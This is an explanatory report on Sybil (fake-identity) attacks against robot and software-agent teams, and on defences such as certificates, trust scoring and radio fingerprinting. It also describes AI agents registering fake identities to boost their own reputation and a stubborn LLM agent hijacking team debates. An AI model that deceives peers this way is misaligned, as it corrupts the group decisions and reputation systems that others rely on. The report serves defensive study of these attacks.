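# Fake identities in robot and software-agent teams: trust, authentication and the cost of false detections

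## What a fake team member is and why it matters

A multi-robot team is a group of robots that exchange messages, usually by radio, and act on what they receive. Delivery drones need customers' positions, mapping robots merge the rooms each has scanned, and vehicles in a convoy agree on a common speed and direction. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023) divides such work into shared sensing, where members pool measurements to form a picture that none could form alone, and shared computing, where they pass partial results around until the team has a joint answer. Software agents can form teams too. A software agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that plans a task, uses tools, checks the outcome and continues. Several agents may divide a job, debate an answer or look up each other's records before making a deal.

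Every message in a team carries an identity, which may be just a number, and the receiving member usually treats each identity as a separate teammate. In a Sybil attack, one attacker exploits that assumption by using several identities to gain more influence than one member should have. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested the name, after a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Voting is an obvious target because an attacker with several identities can cast several votes. According to MIT News' *Security for multirobot systems*, most planning methods for robot teams include some kind of vote, in which each robot makes a recommendation from its own limited observations and the team combines the recommendations.

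### Legitimate, malicious and spoofed

A legitimate member is a robot or agent that exists, has the right to take part and follows the team's protocol, meaning the agreed rules for sending and using messages. A malicious member is also real but sends false information, with or without invented identities. A spoofed identity is an invented member with no separate robot or agent behind it. If one hacked drone sends messages under six names, it looks like six drones to its teammates, but it is one malicious member with five spoofed identities.

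*Crowd Vetting* (Mallmann-Trenn, Cavorsi and Gil, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of malicious robot. A "spawning adversary" broadcasts under several identities, while a "hidden adversary" sends false information under only its own identity. The distinction matters because several identities that share one transmitter leave a physical trace in the radio signal, whereas a hidden adversary's signal looks like any honest robot's.

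### Why messages alone cannot settle who is real

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines how well a computer can tell other machines apart when it knows them only through messages. Ideally it would accept every legitimate identity and no counterfeit one. In a Sybil attack, one machine poses as several. Douceur proved that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a separate machine, except under assumptions about resources and coordination that no large practical system meets.

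In this argument, a computer can get information from a trusted agency, its own tests, or the word of other strangers. Without the agency, it can start with its own tests. Two identities can show that they are two machines only by performing a task that one machine could not do alone, so the test has to use up something limited. The computer can demand a reply within a short interval, ask each identity to store a large block of data that does not compress, or set a puzzle, such as finding a string whose hash (a digest that nobody can predict without computing it) ends in a given number of zeros. Solving this puzzle takes many hash computations, while checking an answer takes only one.

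Such tests must be easy enough for the weakest legitimate machine, so an attacker with ten times that machine's resources can pass under ten names. They must also test all newcomers at once. If the computer tests them one after another, the attacker can solve a puzzle under one name and then reuse the same processor for the next, as often as it likes. Storage tests partly avoid this second problem because the computer can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data, but they take up most of the storage that honest members need for their work.

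Vouching does not close the gap. If the computer accepts any newcomer that five accepted members vouch for, an attacker that holds five accepted identities can vouch for an unlimited number of others. Even an attacker with only the weakest machine can gain extra identities if the honest members do not run their tests at the same time. If there are 100 honest members, the attacker can divide them into 20 groups of five and pass each group's test at a separate moment under a separate name, so that five honest members vouch for each of the 20 names. If each faulty machine holds 20 identities, a system that can tolerate a third of its identities being faulty can tolerate only a sixtieth of its machines being faulty.

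Some systems that seem to manage without an authority rely on a hidden one. For example, identifying members by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that allocate those addresses.

How far Douceur's result applies to robots depends on how equal their resources and how simultaneous their tests are, and on what they can physically observe about one another. A team of eight identical drones comes much closer to equal resources and simultaneous tests than a worldwide file-sharing network does, although an attacker can still bring a better computer. More importantly, the result concerns machines that have no direct physical knowledge of one another. The model excludes direct physical links because such a link would itself identify the machine at the other end. A robot has a body and a transmitter in a particular place, so a camera or a radio receiver can supply some of the knowledge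 that the model excludes. Software agents that meet over the internet cannot get this physical knowledge.

### How invented members move an average

Many robot teams reach agreement through consensus, a procedure in which members repeatedly average their own value with their neighbours' until all agree. At each step a robot computes

new value = w₀ × own value + w₁ × first neighbour's value + w₂ × second neighbour's value + …

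where the weights w are not negative and add up to 1. Saulnier, Saldaña and colleagues, in *Resilient Flocking for Mobile Robot Teams*, use this kind of rule to let robots agree on a direction of motion.

Suppose four robots can all hear one another and give every value equal weight. They propose headings of 10, 12, 14 and 16 degrees, and all turn to the average, 13 degrees. This is the nominal consensus, the value the legitimate members would reach without an attacker. If an attacker joins and sends 40, the average rises to 18.4. If the attacker sends 40 under six identities, it supplies six of the ten values and the average rises to 29.2, so one intruder has more influence over the heading than the four honest robots combined.

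That is the result of a single round of averaging. If the rounds continue and the attacker stays at 40, even one false identity makes all the honest robots converge to 40. Their distance from 40 shrinks each round to four fifths of its previous value with one false identity, and to four tenths with six.

| Round | Honest heading, one false identity | Honest heading, six false identities |
|---|---|---|
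| 1 | 18.4° | 29.2° |
| 2 | 22.7° | 35.7° |
| 3 | 26.2° | 38.3° |
| 4 | 28.9° | 39.3° |
| 15 | 39.1° | 40.0° |

Both columns converge to the same value. *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks* (2010) proves the general result that, in a linear averaging network, one misbehaving member that holds a constant value can steer the others to any value it chooses. Extra identities only speed this up, here bringing the others within one degree in four rounds instead of fifteen. For a moving team, the speed matters because it leaves less time for anyone to notice.

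Extra identities help an attacker more if it lies only once. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes a member that misreports its starting value and then follows the averaging rule like everyone else. Nobody can detect the lie from the messages, because only the member itself knows its true starting value. In the heading example, the team's final heading then depends on how many identities the attacker has. It is 18.4 degrees with one identity and 29.2 with six.

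Invented members also defeat defences that assume a limited number of liars. A common one is the W-MSR algorithm (Weighted-Mean Subsequence-Reduced). Its designer picks a number F, the most liars the team should withstand. In each round, every robot ignores up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below its own, and averages the rest. With F = 1 and one attacker at 40, every honest robot drops the 40, and the four settle on 14 degrees, which is not quite 13 but lies within the range they proposed. With six identities at 40, each robot drops one of them and keeps five, and after one round the honest headings lie between 28 and just over 30 degrees.

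According to Saulnier and colleagues, a team needs at least 4F + 1 members, liars included, to reach agreement safely when up to F of them are liars. Withstanding one liar therefore takes four honest robots, and withstanding six takes 19. An attacker can add a fake identity at almost no cost, but the defender needs three more honest robots to withstand each additional one.

Voting protocols between computers have the same weakness. Many of them guarantee a correct result only if the number of members n is at least 3f + 1, where f is the number of faulty ones. In the attack model of *Agentic-SecPBFT* (2026), a proposal for securing such votes over wireless networks, the attack succeeds once the attacker's identities outnumber the faults that the enlarged network appears to tolerate. For example, nine honest machines and one attacker with seven identities look like a network of 16, which should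 tolerate five faulty members, but the attacker controls seven.

When language-model agents argue as a team, their opinions combine in a way that is close to averaging. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, modelled these discussions with a formula from social science in which each agent's next opinion mixes its original belief, its current opinion and its neighbours' opinions. The formula closely matched the behaviour of real agent teams, and a single very stubborn and persuasive agent could take over the outcome. Unlike under plain averaging, an agent that holds on to its original belief does not have to drift all the way to the attacker's position. This helps the defender, but if every agent holds on to its original belief, the team has trouble agreeing on anything.

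### Other harms

When service robots spread out to cover an area, for example to provide a wireless connection, an attacker can invent a crowd of clients near itself and draw the robots away from real ones, as Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2015) describe in *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks*. In drone delivery, fake clients supply fake addresses, and the drone wastes time flying to places where nobody is waiting.

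*Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of eight drones mapping offices, warehouses, forests and tunnels. Each drone announces which frontier (the edge of the known space) it is heading for, and the others stay away from that spot. One compromised drone invented teammates that claimed frontiers and sent made-up scans. Without an attacker, the teams explored 99.8% of the space. One crude fake reduced the average to 92.7%, and eight reduced it to 75.1%. The effect was largest in offices, where 45% was left unexplored, because a false claim or a false wall at one doorway can hide everything behind it. In open warehouses, the same attack reduced coverage by only 12%. The teams stopped early with maps that looked complete, although no drone had crashed and no message had gone missing.

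Software agents that create fake identities usually do so to improve their reputation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of an agent that registers identities A, B and C and uses them to post good reviews of its own identity D, so that a stranger who looks up D finds a well-reviewed trading partner. The report also cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. That is nearly 90 agents per person, but it is weak evidence of attacks, since a person may have good reasons to run many agents. Running many agents becomes a problem when other members treat them as independent of each other.

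### Two ways to be wrong

Any defence has to decide which members to trust, and it can fail in two ways. A missed fake is a spoofed identity or malicious member judged legitimate, and a false detection is a legitimate member judged fake. All the damage described so far comes from missed fakes, but a team that drops every member who looks odd could also lose legitimate ones.

Wrongly dropping a genuine robot can do more harm when the robots don't all hear one another. In the heading example, all four do, and dropping the one that proposed 16 degrees only makes the other three agree on 12 instead of 13. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* includes a network of two tightly connected halves, one starting at 0 and the other at 1, in which every member ignores the highest and lowest values it receives. Each member then discards exactly the messages from the other half, so the halves stay at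 0 and 1 forever, even though there is no attacker.

Mahesh and colleagues report that a drone wrongly revoked an honest teammate only twice in 2,350 simulated missions. However, those missions include ones flown without any defence, in which no drone could revoke another, and the simulated drones always knew their own positions exactly, which real ones do not. The defence can also slow a team even when it makes no false detections. Under the strictest basic rule, a drone ignores a teammate until it has seen that teammate's body itself, or until two other drones that it has seen have done so. With no attacker present, this rule raised the time to explore 90% of a map from 134 to 155 seconds.

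### The order of the defence

Defence begins at admission, where members use keys and certificates to check who is entitled to join. If every drone had to sign its messages, an attacker could not make up new identities at will. But someone has to hand out the keys beforehand, and a compromised drone still holds a valid one. Where keys are missing or stolen, robots can use the radio signal to check whether two identities share one transmitter. Each measurement is noisy, so a robot has to collect enough of them before it judges a neighbour. It can then compare its judgement with those of other robots, though some of them may send false reports.

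The robot must then decide whether to cut the link and ignore everything the suspect sends, weighing the harm of keeping a fake against the loss of a genuine partner. If it remains unsure, it can keep the link and give the suspect less weight. These measures don't deal with a malicious member that has one genuine identity, because it passes every identity check and can be caught only by what it reports. As Gil and colleagues write, "authentication does not equal trustworthiness". In software-agent teams, the defender must do the same job without a radio signal to examine.

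## Admitting robots by keys and certificates

Names alone can't keep fake members out of a team, because anyone who overhears a name can use it. Most systems therefore tie each name to a key pair, two long numbers that a robot generates together. The robot shares the public key and keeps the private key secret. It can use the private key to compute a digital signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce one.

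### How a robot proves who it is

Key pairs alone do not stop a Sybil attack, since an attacker can generate thousands of them in a second. The team also needs a certificate authority, a trusted party that vouches for particular public keys. It is often just a computer that the fleet's operator keeps locked away. Admission then takes six steps.

1. The operator installs the authority's public key on every robot before the team sets out.
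2. Each robot generates its key pair, and the authority signs a certificate that contains the robot's name, its public key and the dates between which the certificate is valid.
3. When robot A wants to join robot B, A sends its certificate. B checks the authority's signature and the dates, and makes sure that the authority has not withdrawn the certificate.
4. B sends A a challenge, a random number that B has never used before.
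5. A signs the number with its private key and returns the signature, which B checks against the public key in A's certificate.
6. The two swap roles, and B proves its identity to A.

The challenge is necessary because certificates are public. An eavesdropper can copy A's certificate and send it to B but cannot sign B's random number. Replaying a signature recorded earlier also fails, because it was made for a different number.

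A certificate expires automatically on its end date. If a robot goes missing before then, the authority can revoke its certificate by adding it to a certificate revocation list, as Ubuntu's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features* explains. Only robots that have received the updated list will reject the certificate.

### What the proof leaves open

This exchange proves to B that whoever answered holds the private key that matches the certificate, but not that each key belongs to a different robot. In ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a software framework that many robots run on, a certificate belongs to an "enclave", a process or group of processes with the same identity and access rules. According to the ROS 2 documentation, whoever deploys the system can map enclaves to processes, users or devices. A robot that runs its camera and its navigation in separate enclaves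 holds two valid certificates, so a teammate that counts certificates would count it as two members. Certificates therefore stop a Sybil attack only if the authority checks, before signing, that each request comes from a different robot, which cryptography cannot do for it.

The proof also does not show that the robot is still under its owner's control. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019), in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, pointed out that the security layer in ROS 2 assumes the operating system underneath it is sound and does not keep checking. They exploited this with a process that spied on the encryption library, and by tampering with the file that specifies where the software's secrets are. Drone swarms are exposed more directly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, observe that existing schemes mostly verify a drone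 when it first connects, but an attacker may capture it afterwards. Only behaviour can reveal a captured drone or a robot whose owner was dishonest from the start.

Software faults can also defeat a sound identity check. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-24012*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, some vendors' software verified permission documents incorrectly, so an attacker with valid certificates could take full control of a protected robot network.

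### Who issues the credentials, and what it costs

In ROS 2 the operator acts as the authority. Each enclave needs six files, three for its identity and three for its permissions. The identity files are the authority's certificate, the enclave's own certificate and its private key. According to ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore*, an operator would typically create the authority off-line and put it on the robot during initial setup, using either one authority per robot or one for a whole fleet. By default a single authority signs both identities and permissions. This is convenient, but anyone who steals that authority's private key can create any number of members and grant them any permission.

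Signatures require little computation because robots need them mainly at the start. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) describes how two participants authenticate each other with signatures, then protect their messages with a faster symmetric method, in which both sides use the same secret key. The manual work is a larger burden, because someone has to generate a certificate for every participant, write the access rules as structured text files and distribute the authority's credentials. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of security research on remotely operated four-legged robots, reports that many research and working deployments skip these tasks entirely.

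*On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a compromised program could keep its access to a ROS 2 system after the operator had revoked its certificate. According to the project's page, *Secure SROS2*, the ROS 2 developers followed Deng and colleagues' suggestion and added certificate revocation to their development version in July 2022. When they announced *SROS2*, the developers of the tools that generate the security files listed updating certificates and keys as a weakness.

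One operator cannot vouch for robots that belong to someone else. *RoboComm* (Singh and Pandey, 2025) addresses this case with the example of a delivery robot that runs low on battery and wants to buy a charge from a stranger's robot. Each robot creates its own decentralised identifier, a name that is tied to a key pair and not issued by a central registry. It also carries credentials about its make and specifications, signed by issuers from a published list. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold jointly, records the approved issuers and whether each identifier is active or revoked. The robot with the flat battery broadcasts its identifier and credential. A robot with charge to spare verifies the issuer's signature, looks up the identifier and trades only if it is active.

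Any robot can create identifiers, so protection against Sybil attacks depends entirely on the issuers, and Singh and Pandey acknowledge that an issuer acts as a certificate authority. Each organisation certifies its own robots, so a dishonest organisation on the list could certify fifty robots that do not exist. Singh and Pandey accept that a bad buyer can cheat a seller once, after which the seller can put it on a private blocklist, but a buyer with fifty identities could cheat the same seller fifty times.

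On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small and cheap computer, signing a transaction took 1.873 milliseconds on average, verifying one took 1.28 and generating the robot's identity document took 3.046. The document takes up 563 bytes and a transaction 480. The ledger ran on a laptop, and the timings exclude looking anything up on it, which is probably the slowest step. Only a few robots in each organisation keep a current copy of the ledger, and the rest have to query them.

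Hanafy, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *The Internet of Collaborating Things*, propose giving visiting robots limited, temporary access. In their example, a delivery robot enters an apartment building. The building's control software checks the robot's credentials and an attestation, which is evidence of what software the robot is running. It then issues short-lived signed tokens that cover only what the delivery requires, such as the map, the lift and one door lock. The building's message system checks the tokens whenever the robot uses them, and the control software cancels them when the robot leaves.

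A stolen token is of little use under this scheme, and the attestation may expose a tampered robot that a certificate check would admit. But Hanafy and colleagues do not report measurements of the checks' overhead or explain how two owners with no earlier relationship come to accept each other's credentials. They have an AI agent, probably one based on a language model, make the access decisions, and they concede that such an agent may make things up and grant too much access.

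### Counting types of robot instead of names

Signatures can also limit the damage once an attacker has got in. Mitra, Ghawash and colleagues (2020), in *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust*, studied networks of sensors that track a changing quantity together, where some sensors depend on their neighbours for what they cannot measure. They give each sensor a type, called a colour, according to its hardware and software, and assume that an attacker who gets into one type cannot get into the others. A sensor with neighbours of at least three types sorts the values it receives and, starting from each end, discards values until it reaches one from a different type than the most extreme value at that end.

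Suppose a robot receives 10 from a red neighbour, 12 from a blue one and 14 from a white one. An attacker that has copied the red neighbour's identity sends 40 under six more names, which all count as red because they carry the red neighbour's digital signature. The robot discards the six 40s from the top and stops at the white 14, then discards the red 10 from the bottom and stops at the blue 12. The remaining values, 12 and 14, average 13, and the result would be the same with six hundred copies. The W-MSR rule with F = 1 would drop only one of the six 40s.

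Mitra and colleagues contrast this guarantee with methods that examine radio signals, which give only probabilities because radio is noisy. Their guarantee is certain, but only under demanding conditions. Each robot must know the true type of every neighbour, including malicious ones. If the attacker obtained valid identities of two types, say red and blue, the robot would stop at a 40 and use it. Every member that depends on others also needs neighbours of three types or one neighbour that no attacker can compromise. Finding the best members to protect, or the best way to distribute three types, is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on large networks.

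The rule also discards values from honest robots. If there were no attacker in the example, the robot would discard 10 and 14 and keep only 12.

### An identity broadcast without a signature

The US Remote ID rule requires a drone to broadcast its identity, position and velocity, and the position of its control station, but does not require it to prove its identity. The identity can be the drone's serial number or a session ID. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected manufacturers to use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth so that ordinary phones could receive the messages, according to its *RemoteID Executive Summary* (2021). The final rule, FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), dropped an earlier plan to require identification over a network as well.

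The regulation, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft*, has barred most flights without remote identification since 16 September 2023. In *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, Yeke, Pant and colleagues (2025) say compliance became mandatory on 16 March 2024, when the FAA's grace period on enforcement ended. The requirement was still in the eCFR, the US government's online code of federal regulations, in August 2026.

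Remote ID has neither authentication nor encryption, as Yeke and colleagues point out. Manufacturers must declare that their products meet the rule, according to FAA's *Remote ID toolkit Industry*, but someone who receives a message cannot tell whether it came from a declared drone or from a laptop with a radio.

This matters most when other drones use the messages to steer. Yeke and colleagues built a tool that searches for false position reports that would disrupt collision avoidance. They tested it on two widely studied avoidance methods, in simulators and with small real drones. Attacks with five false reports succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, and a single false report could cause a collision. They assumed that the drones had no cameras to check the reports, which is realistic, since only 0.8% of drones in 32,190 flight logs from a common autopilot used vision sensors.

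The weakness extends beyond drones. The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026) found that the FAA had not finished assessing or mitigating spoofing and similar radio threats to aircraft communications.

### Teams whose members come and go

Researchers disagree about whether keys suit teams with changing membership. Wang and colleagues describe swarms in which drones often join, leave and change roles, and they consider a single check on entry inadequate. Hanafy and colleagues object that commercial platforms rely on a preset list of devices and one vendor's identity system, which doesn't help with unregistered robots. Singh and Pandey add that a robot may be unable to reach a central identity service when it needs it, and that the service's failure can stop the whole team.

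Certificates, however, let robots that have never met authenticate each other without contacting a third party. If every pair of robots had to share its own secret, a team of eight would need 28 secrets, and a ninth robot would need eight more. With certificates, the ninth robot needs only its own certificate, and the other eight need no changes. Keys are also hard to replace on robots that nobody can inspect in person. *WEPWAWET-CORE* (2026), which describes signing hardware for spacecraft, gives the example of a swarm of small satellites that share estimates of their position and orientation. The swarm works only if each satellite can authenticate its neighbours for the whole mission.

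Turnover seems a weaker objection to keys than mixed ownership. A warehouse operator can certify every robot on the day it arrives and then swap robots between teams as often as it likes. A visiting robot from an unknown firm needs an issuer that both owners have agreed to accept. Even with one owner, departures are harder to handle than arrivals, because every team member has to learn of a revocation. Short-lived credentials avoid this, since the authority can stop renewing them. Neither Singh and Pandey nor Hanafy and colleagues tested their scheme on a team with members joining and leaving, so the dispute rests more on argument than on evidence.

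### Genuine robots that fail the check

A key check can reject a legitimate member even when no attacker is present and the cryptography works correctly. The simplest cause is an expired certificate. If an operator certified the whole fleet on one day and forgot to renew, every robot would reject every other robot on the same day. Longer validity periods make this rarer, and the sample credential in RoboComm is valid from 2010 to 2030. But a thief could then use a stolen key for years to gain the trust of any robot that had not received notice of its revocation.

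Clocks cause similar trouble. A robot whose clock resets to 1970 after a battery change will treat every current certificate as not yet valid. Short-lived tokens need more accurate clocks than certificates do. If tokens last five minutes, a robot whose clock is six minutes fast will refuse all of them. Robots that take the time from GPS also depend on a signal that an attacker can forge.

A robot that loses contact with the authority cannot check whether a neighbour's certificate is still good. It can accept the certificate and risk a missed fake, or refuse it and risk a false detection. With short-lived credentials, designers make this choice in advance when they set the lifetime. Suppose a credential lasts T minutes and robots renew theirs every R minutes. If the authority stops renewing a captured robot's credential, the robot keeps its access for at most T minutes. A legitimate robot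 that loses contact just before a renewal has T − R minutes before its teammates drop it.

| Credential lasts | Renewal every | Captured robot keeps access for up to | Honest robot survives an outage of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min | 10 min | 60 min | 50 min |
| 10 min | 5 min | 10 min | 5 min |

Renewing more often helps honest robots a little, but it cannot guarantee that they survive an outage longer than T. A drone mapping a basement could easily be out of contact for more than five minutes, so the stricter setting would suit it poorly.

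A team can avoid some of these errors by treating different failures differently. If a robot signs the challenge correctly but its certificate expired an hour ago, the renewal is probably just late, while a wrong signature is much stronger evidence of a fake. Fixed rules leave less room for such judgement. Under Remote ID, a drone that stops broadcasting has to land as soon as practicable, so a broken transmitter can ground a legitimate drone.

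### Longer signatures on short radio messages

A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key in the signature schemes that most robots use today. The US standards agency NIST has therefore standardised replacements. The main one is ML-DSA, whose three strengths have signatures of 2,420, 3,309 and 4,627 bytes, according to *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026). NIST's alternative, SLH-DSA, rests on more cautious mathematical assumptions, but its signatures take 7,856 to 17,088 bytes, as *Lattice* (2026) reports. RoboComm's identity documents list keys for Ed25519, whose signatures take 64 bytes. The smallest ML-DSA signature is about five times as long as a whole RoboComm transaction.

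Signature length matters because many robots use radios with small packets. A Zigbee radio, for example, sends at most 127 bytes per packet, so a long signature takes several packets, and the receiver needs all of them. The table assumes that the signature fills each packet and that the radio loses 5% of packets at random and does not resend them.

| Signature | Bytes | Zigbee packets | Chance that all arrive |
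|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (today) | 64 | 1 | 95% |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 20 | 36% |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 | 27 | 25% |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 37 | 15% |
| SLH-DSA, shortest | 7,856 | 62 | 4% |

Without resending, a robot that required a complete signature would reject most genuine messages. Resending solves this but takes up radio time that the team needs for other things.

Computing time is not the obstacle. *WEPWAWET-CORE* cites a typical signing time of 0.89 milliseconds for ML-DSA-44 on a modest processor, and *Lattice* reports that checking an ML-DSA-44 signature is faster than checking a common elliptic-curve signature.

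The burden of longer signatures depends on how often a robot has to sign. Robots that authenticate once and then switch to a shared secret, as in ROS 2, send them only at the start. To prove its identity with ML-DSA-44, a robot sends the authority's signature, its own 1,312-byte public key and its signed reply, 6,152 bytes in all, compared with 160 for Ed25519. Each further authority between the robot and the root of trust adds another key and signature. *Signature Placement in Post-Quantum TLS Certificate Hierarchies* (2026), a study of secure web connections, makes the point that two approved standard schemes can still behave differently when used in such chains. A drone that broadcasts to strangers, as under Remote ID, shares no secret with them, so it would have to attach a signature to every message they were meant to verify.

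Some fleets will have to switch soon. According to *WEPWAWET-CORE*, the US National Security Agency requires ML-DSA-87, which has the longest of the three signatures, in national security systems and expects new purchases to comply from January 2027. Other owners now have a reason to hurry too. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Even so, they now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. Three days earlier, eight companies including Amazon, Apple and Google had backed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

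The 5 December statement does not name the affected schemes, so a robot owner cannot tell from it whether the fleet uses one of them. The owner can make sure that both the keys and the signature scheme can be replaced while the robots are in the field. If the operator installed the authority's key by hand and provided no way to update it remotely, someone has to visit every robot to replace it. A remote update avoids the visits, but the robots will check it with the old signature scheme, so the operator has to send it before an attacker can forge signatures in that scheme.

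## Checking from the radio signal whether two identities share one transmitter

Certificates cannot expose a robot that holds several valid keys, but its radio signal may. The robot sends all its messages from one antenna, and a listener can measure how the antenna's location affects the signal.

### Why the name does not change the path

A simple antenna sends radio waves in all directions. Some reach the listener directly and others bounce off walls, floors and furniture first, so the listener receives several copies of the same message from different directions. Gil and colleagues proposed using this effect against Sybil attacks on robot teams in 2015 and extended the work in 2017. In their example, one copy comes straight from the sender at 40 degrees, weakened by an obstacle, and another bounces off a wall and arrives at 60 degrees.

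If the sender changes its name from "robot 4" to "robot 9", the waves still leave the same antenna, hit the same wall and arrive at 40 and 60 degrees, because the name is only data that they carry. A robot elsewhere in the room would produce different angles. This pattern of arrival directions, with the power received from each, is the sender's spatial fingerprint.

### Measuring the fingerprint by spinning

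A single stationary antenna cannot tell which direction a signal comes from, but a large array can, because the wave reaches each antenna at a slightly different point in its cycle. Such arrays are too bulky for small drones, so Gil and colleagues spin the listening robot on the spot, which moves its antennas through the positions a circular array would occupy. For each message, the Wi-Fi card records the channel, a number that describes how much the signal weakened and how far its phase shifted on the way. A standard algorithm called MUSIC then finds the directions that best fit how the channel changed during the spin. It produces a map of power by compass bearing and elevation angle, with a peak for each path the signal took.

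The robot can measure every client in range in one spin if each sends 25 to 30 packets a second. Noise shifts the peaks slightly. Doubling the distance between the robot's two antennas halves the typical shift, as does receiving four times as many packets. Gil and colleagues estimated the typical shift at 0.7 degrees with antennas 20 cm apart.

The robot needs two antennas because an attacker can vary its transmit power. If it sends loudly under one name and quietly under another, the two look like robots at different distances. But a stronger transmission raises the signal at both of the listener's antennas by the same factor, so the algorithm works with the ratio between them:

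(factor × signal at first antenna) ÷ (factor × signal at second antenna) = signal at first antenna ÷ signal at second antenna

The factor cancels, and the fingerprint stays the same at any power.

### Scoring each client

The listener then gives each client a trust observation α between 0 and 1:

α = h × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × …

The honesty score h is high if the signal comes from the direction of the client's reported position. Each similarity score s compares the client's fingerprint with that of one other client and is close to 1 if the two fingerprints' peaks coincide.

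Suppose a drone hears two legitimate robots and one attacker that uses the names X and Y. A legitimate robot might have h = 0.95 and similarities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 with the other three names, so its α is about 0.91. If the attacker reports its true position as X, then X might have a high h too, say 0.9, but its similarity with Y is 0.97. The factor 1 − 0.97 alone reduces X's α to below 0.03, and it reduces Y's α in the same way.

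The honesty score would be a weak defence on its own because it checks only direction. A fake passes if it claims any point on the line from the listener through the attacker. It can also pass by claiming a position in the direction of a reflection, because the listener uses the nearest peak. The similarity check catches both tricks when the attacker uses several names. Extra listeners also help, because the formula multiplies their scores and a false position has to fit the directions they all measure.

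Position errors can also lower the honesty scores of legitimate robots. The 2015 version allowed for about 2 degrees of error, including errors in reported positions. With that allowance, the scoring function ignores a mismatch of up to about 5 degrees, but a mismatch of 8 degrees reduces h to about 0.01. At a distance of 5 metres, 8 degrees is only 70 cm. The tests used a motion-capture system, whose cameras track positions precisely, so they provide little evidence about robots whose position estimates have drifted.

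### What the tests found

Gil and colleagues used quadrotors as listeners and ten small ground robots as clients, in a 10 by 8 metre room with walls and obstacles. In each run, one quadrotor listened either to ten legitimate clients or to nine legitimate clients and an attacker that reported two to nine additional clients. The quadrotor classified any client with α below 0.5 as fake. For comparison, they tested a simpler method that treats two clients as one transmitter if their signal strengths differ by less than 2 decibels.

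| Attacker | Fakes caught by fingerprint | Legitimate clients wrongly flagged by fingerprint | Fakes caught by signal strength | Legitimate clients wrongly flagged by signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Changing power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

When an attacker varies its transmission power, the simpler method fails to match some of the attacker's fake identities with each other. The attacker's signals also cover a wider range of strengths, so more legitimate clients happen to fall within 2 decibels of a fake. An attacker can therefore vary its power to get real robots rejected. The fingerprint method avoids these problems. Against a moving attacker, however, it caught more fakes than the simpler method but flagged just as many legitimate clients.

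The samples were probably small, since every percentage in the table fits a test with 27 fakes and 33 legitimate clients. If those were the numbers, the fingerprint method made one false detection with a static attacker (3.0%) and two with a moving one (6.1%). One error in 33 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 16%.

If errors struck robots independently, a listener with a 3% false-positive rate that judged ten legitimate robots once each would flag at least one of them 26% of the time. At 6.1%, it would do so 47% of the time.

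### Legitimate robots that stand in line

The method can mistake a legitimate client for a fake identity when the client lies in the same direction as an attacker. Gil and colleagues tested this in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs nearly all reflections, by placing an attacker and a legitimate client 12 metres from the listener and varying the angle between them. When the two were in line, both fingerprints had a single peak in the same direction, so the legitimate client's α was far below 1. It rose quickly at about 3 degrees of separation and was practically 1 beyond 10 degrees.

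The scoring function predicts this threshold. With a typical shift of 0.7 degrees, it scores two peaks as identical until they are about 2.8 degrees apart, and their similarity falls to 0.02 at 4 degrees.

The formula compares every client with every other, so two legitimate robots in line with the listener would make each other look fake even with no attacker. If ten robots stand at random bearings around a listener that can use only compass direction, and there are no reflections, the chance that at least two of them are within 3 degrees of each other is just over one half. A drone overhead can better tell them apart because robots at different distances appear at different vertical angles. Any of the robots can also break the alignment by moving before the next measurement.

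Reflections mostly solve the problem. When Gil and colleagues put a small metal reflector a few metres away in the chamber, the extra path let the method tell the two clients apart even at 0 degrees. In an ordinary room, the walls and obstacles had the same effect. The method therefore works best in cluttered buildings and worst in open air, where many drones work.

### Phones that compare signal strength

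Most radios do not let software read the channel, but nearly all report signal strength. *The Mason Test* (Liu, Bild and colleagues, 2014) shows how a group of devices can use signal strength to check whether two identities share one transmitter, without special hardware and even when some of the devices lie about their measurements.

The method compares signal strength readings from several places. Suppose three phones receive a message under name A at −50, −62 and −71 decibels, and one under name B at −56, −68 and −77. At each phone, the second message is 6 decibels weaker. Two transmitters in different places would almost never produce the same difference everywhere, but one transmitter that lowered its power by 6 decibels would. Noise alters the readings, so the method allows small deviations.

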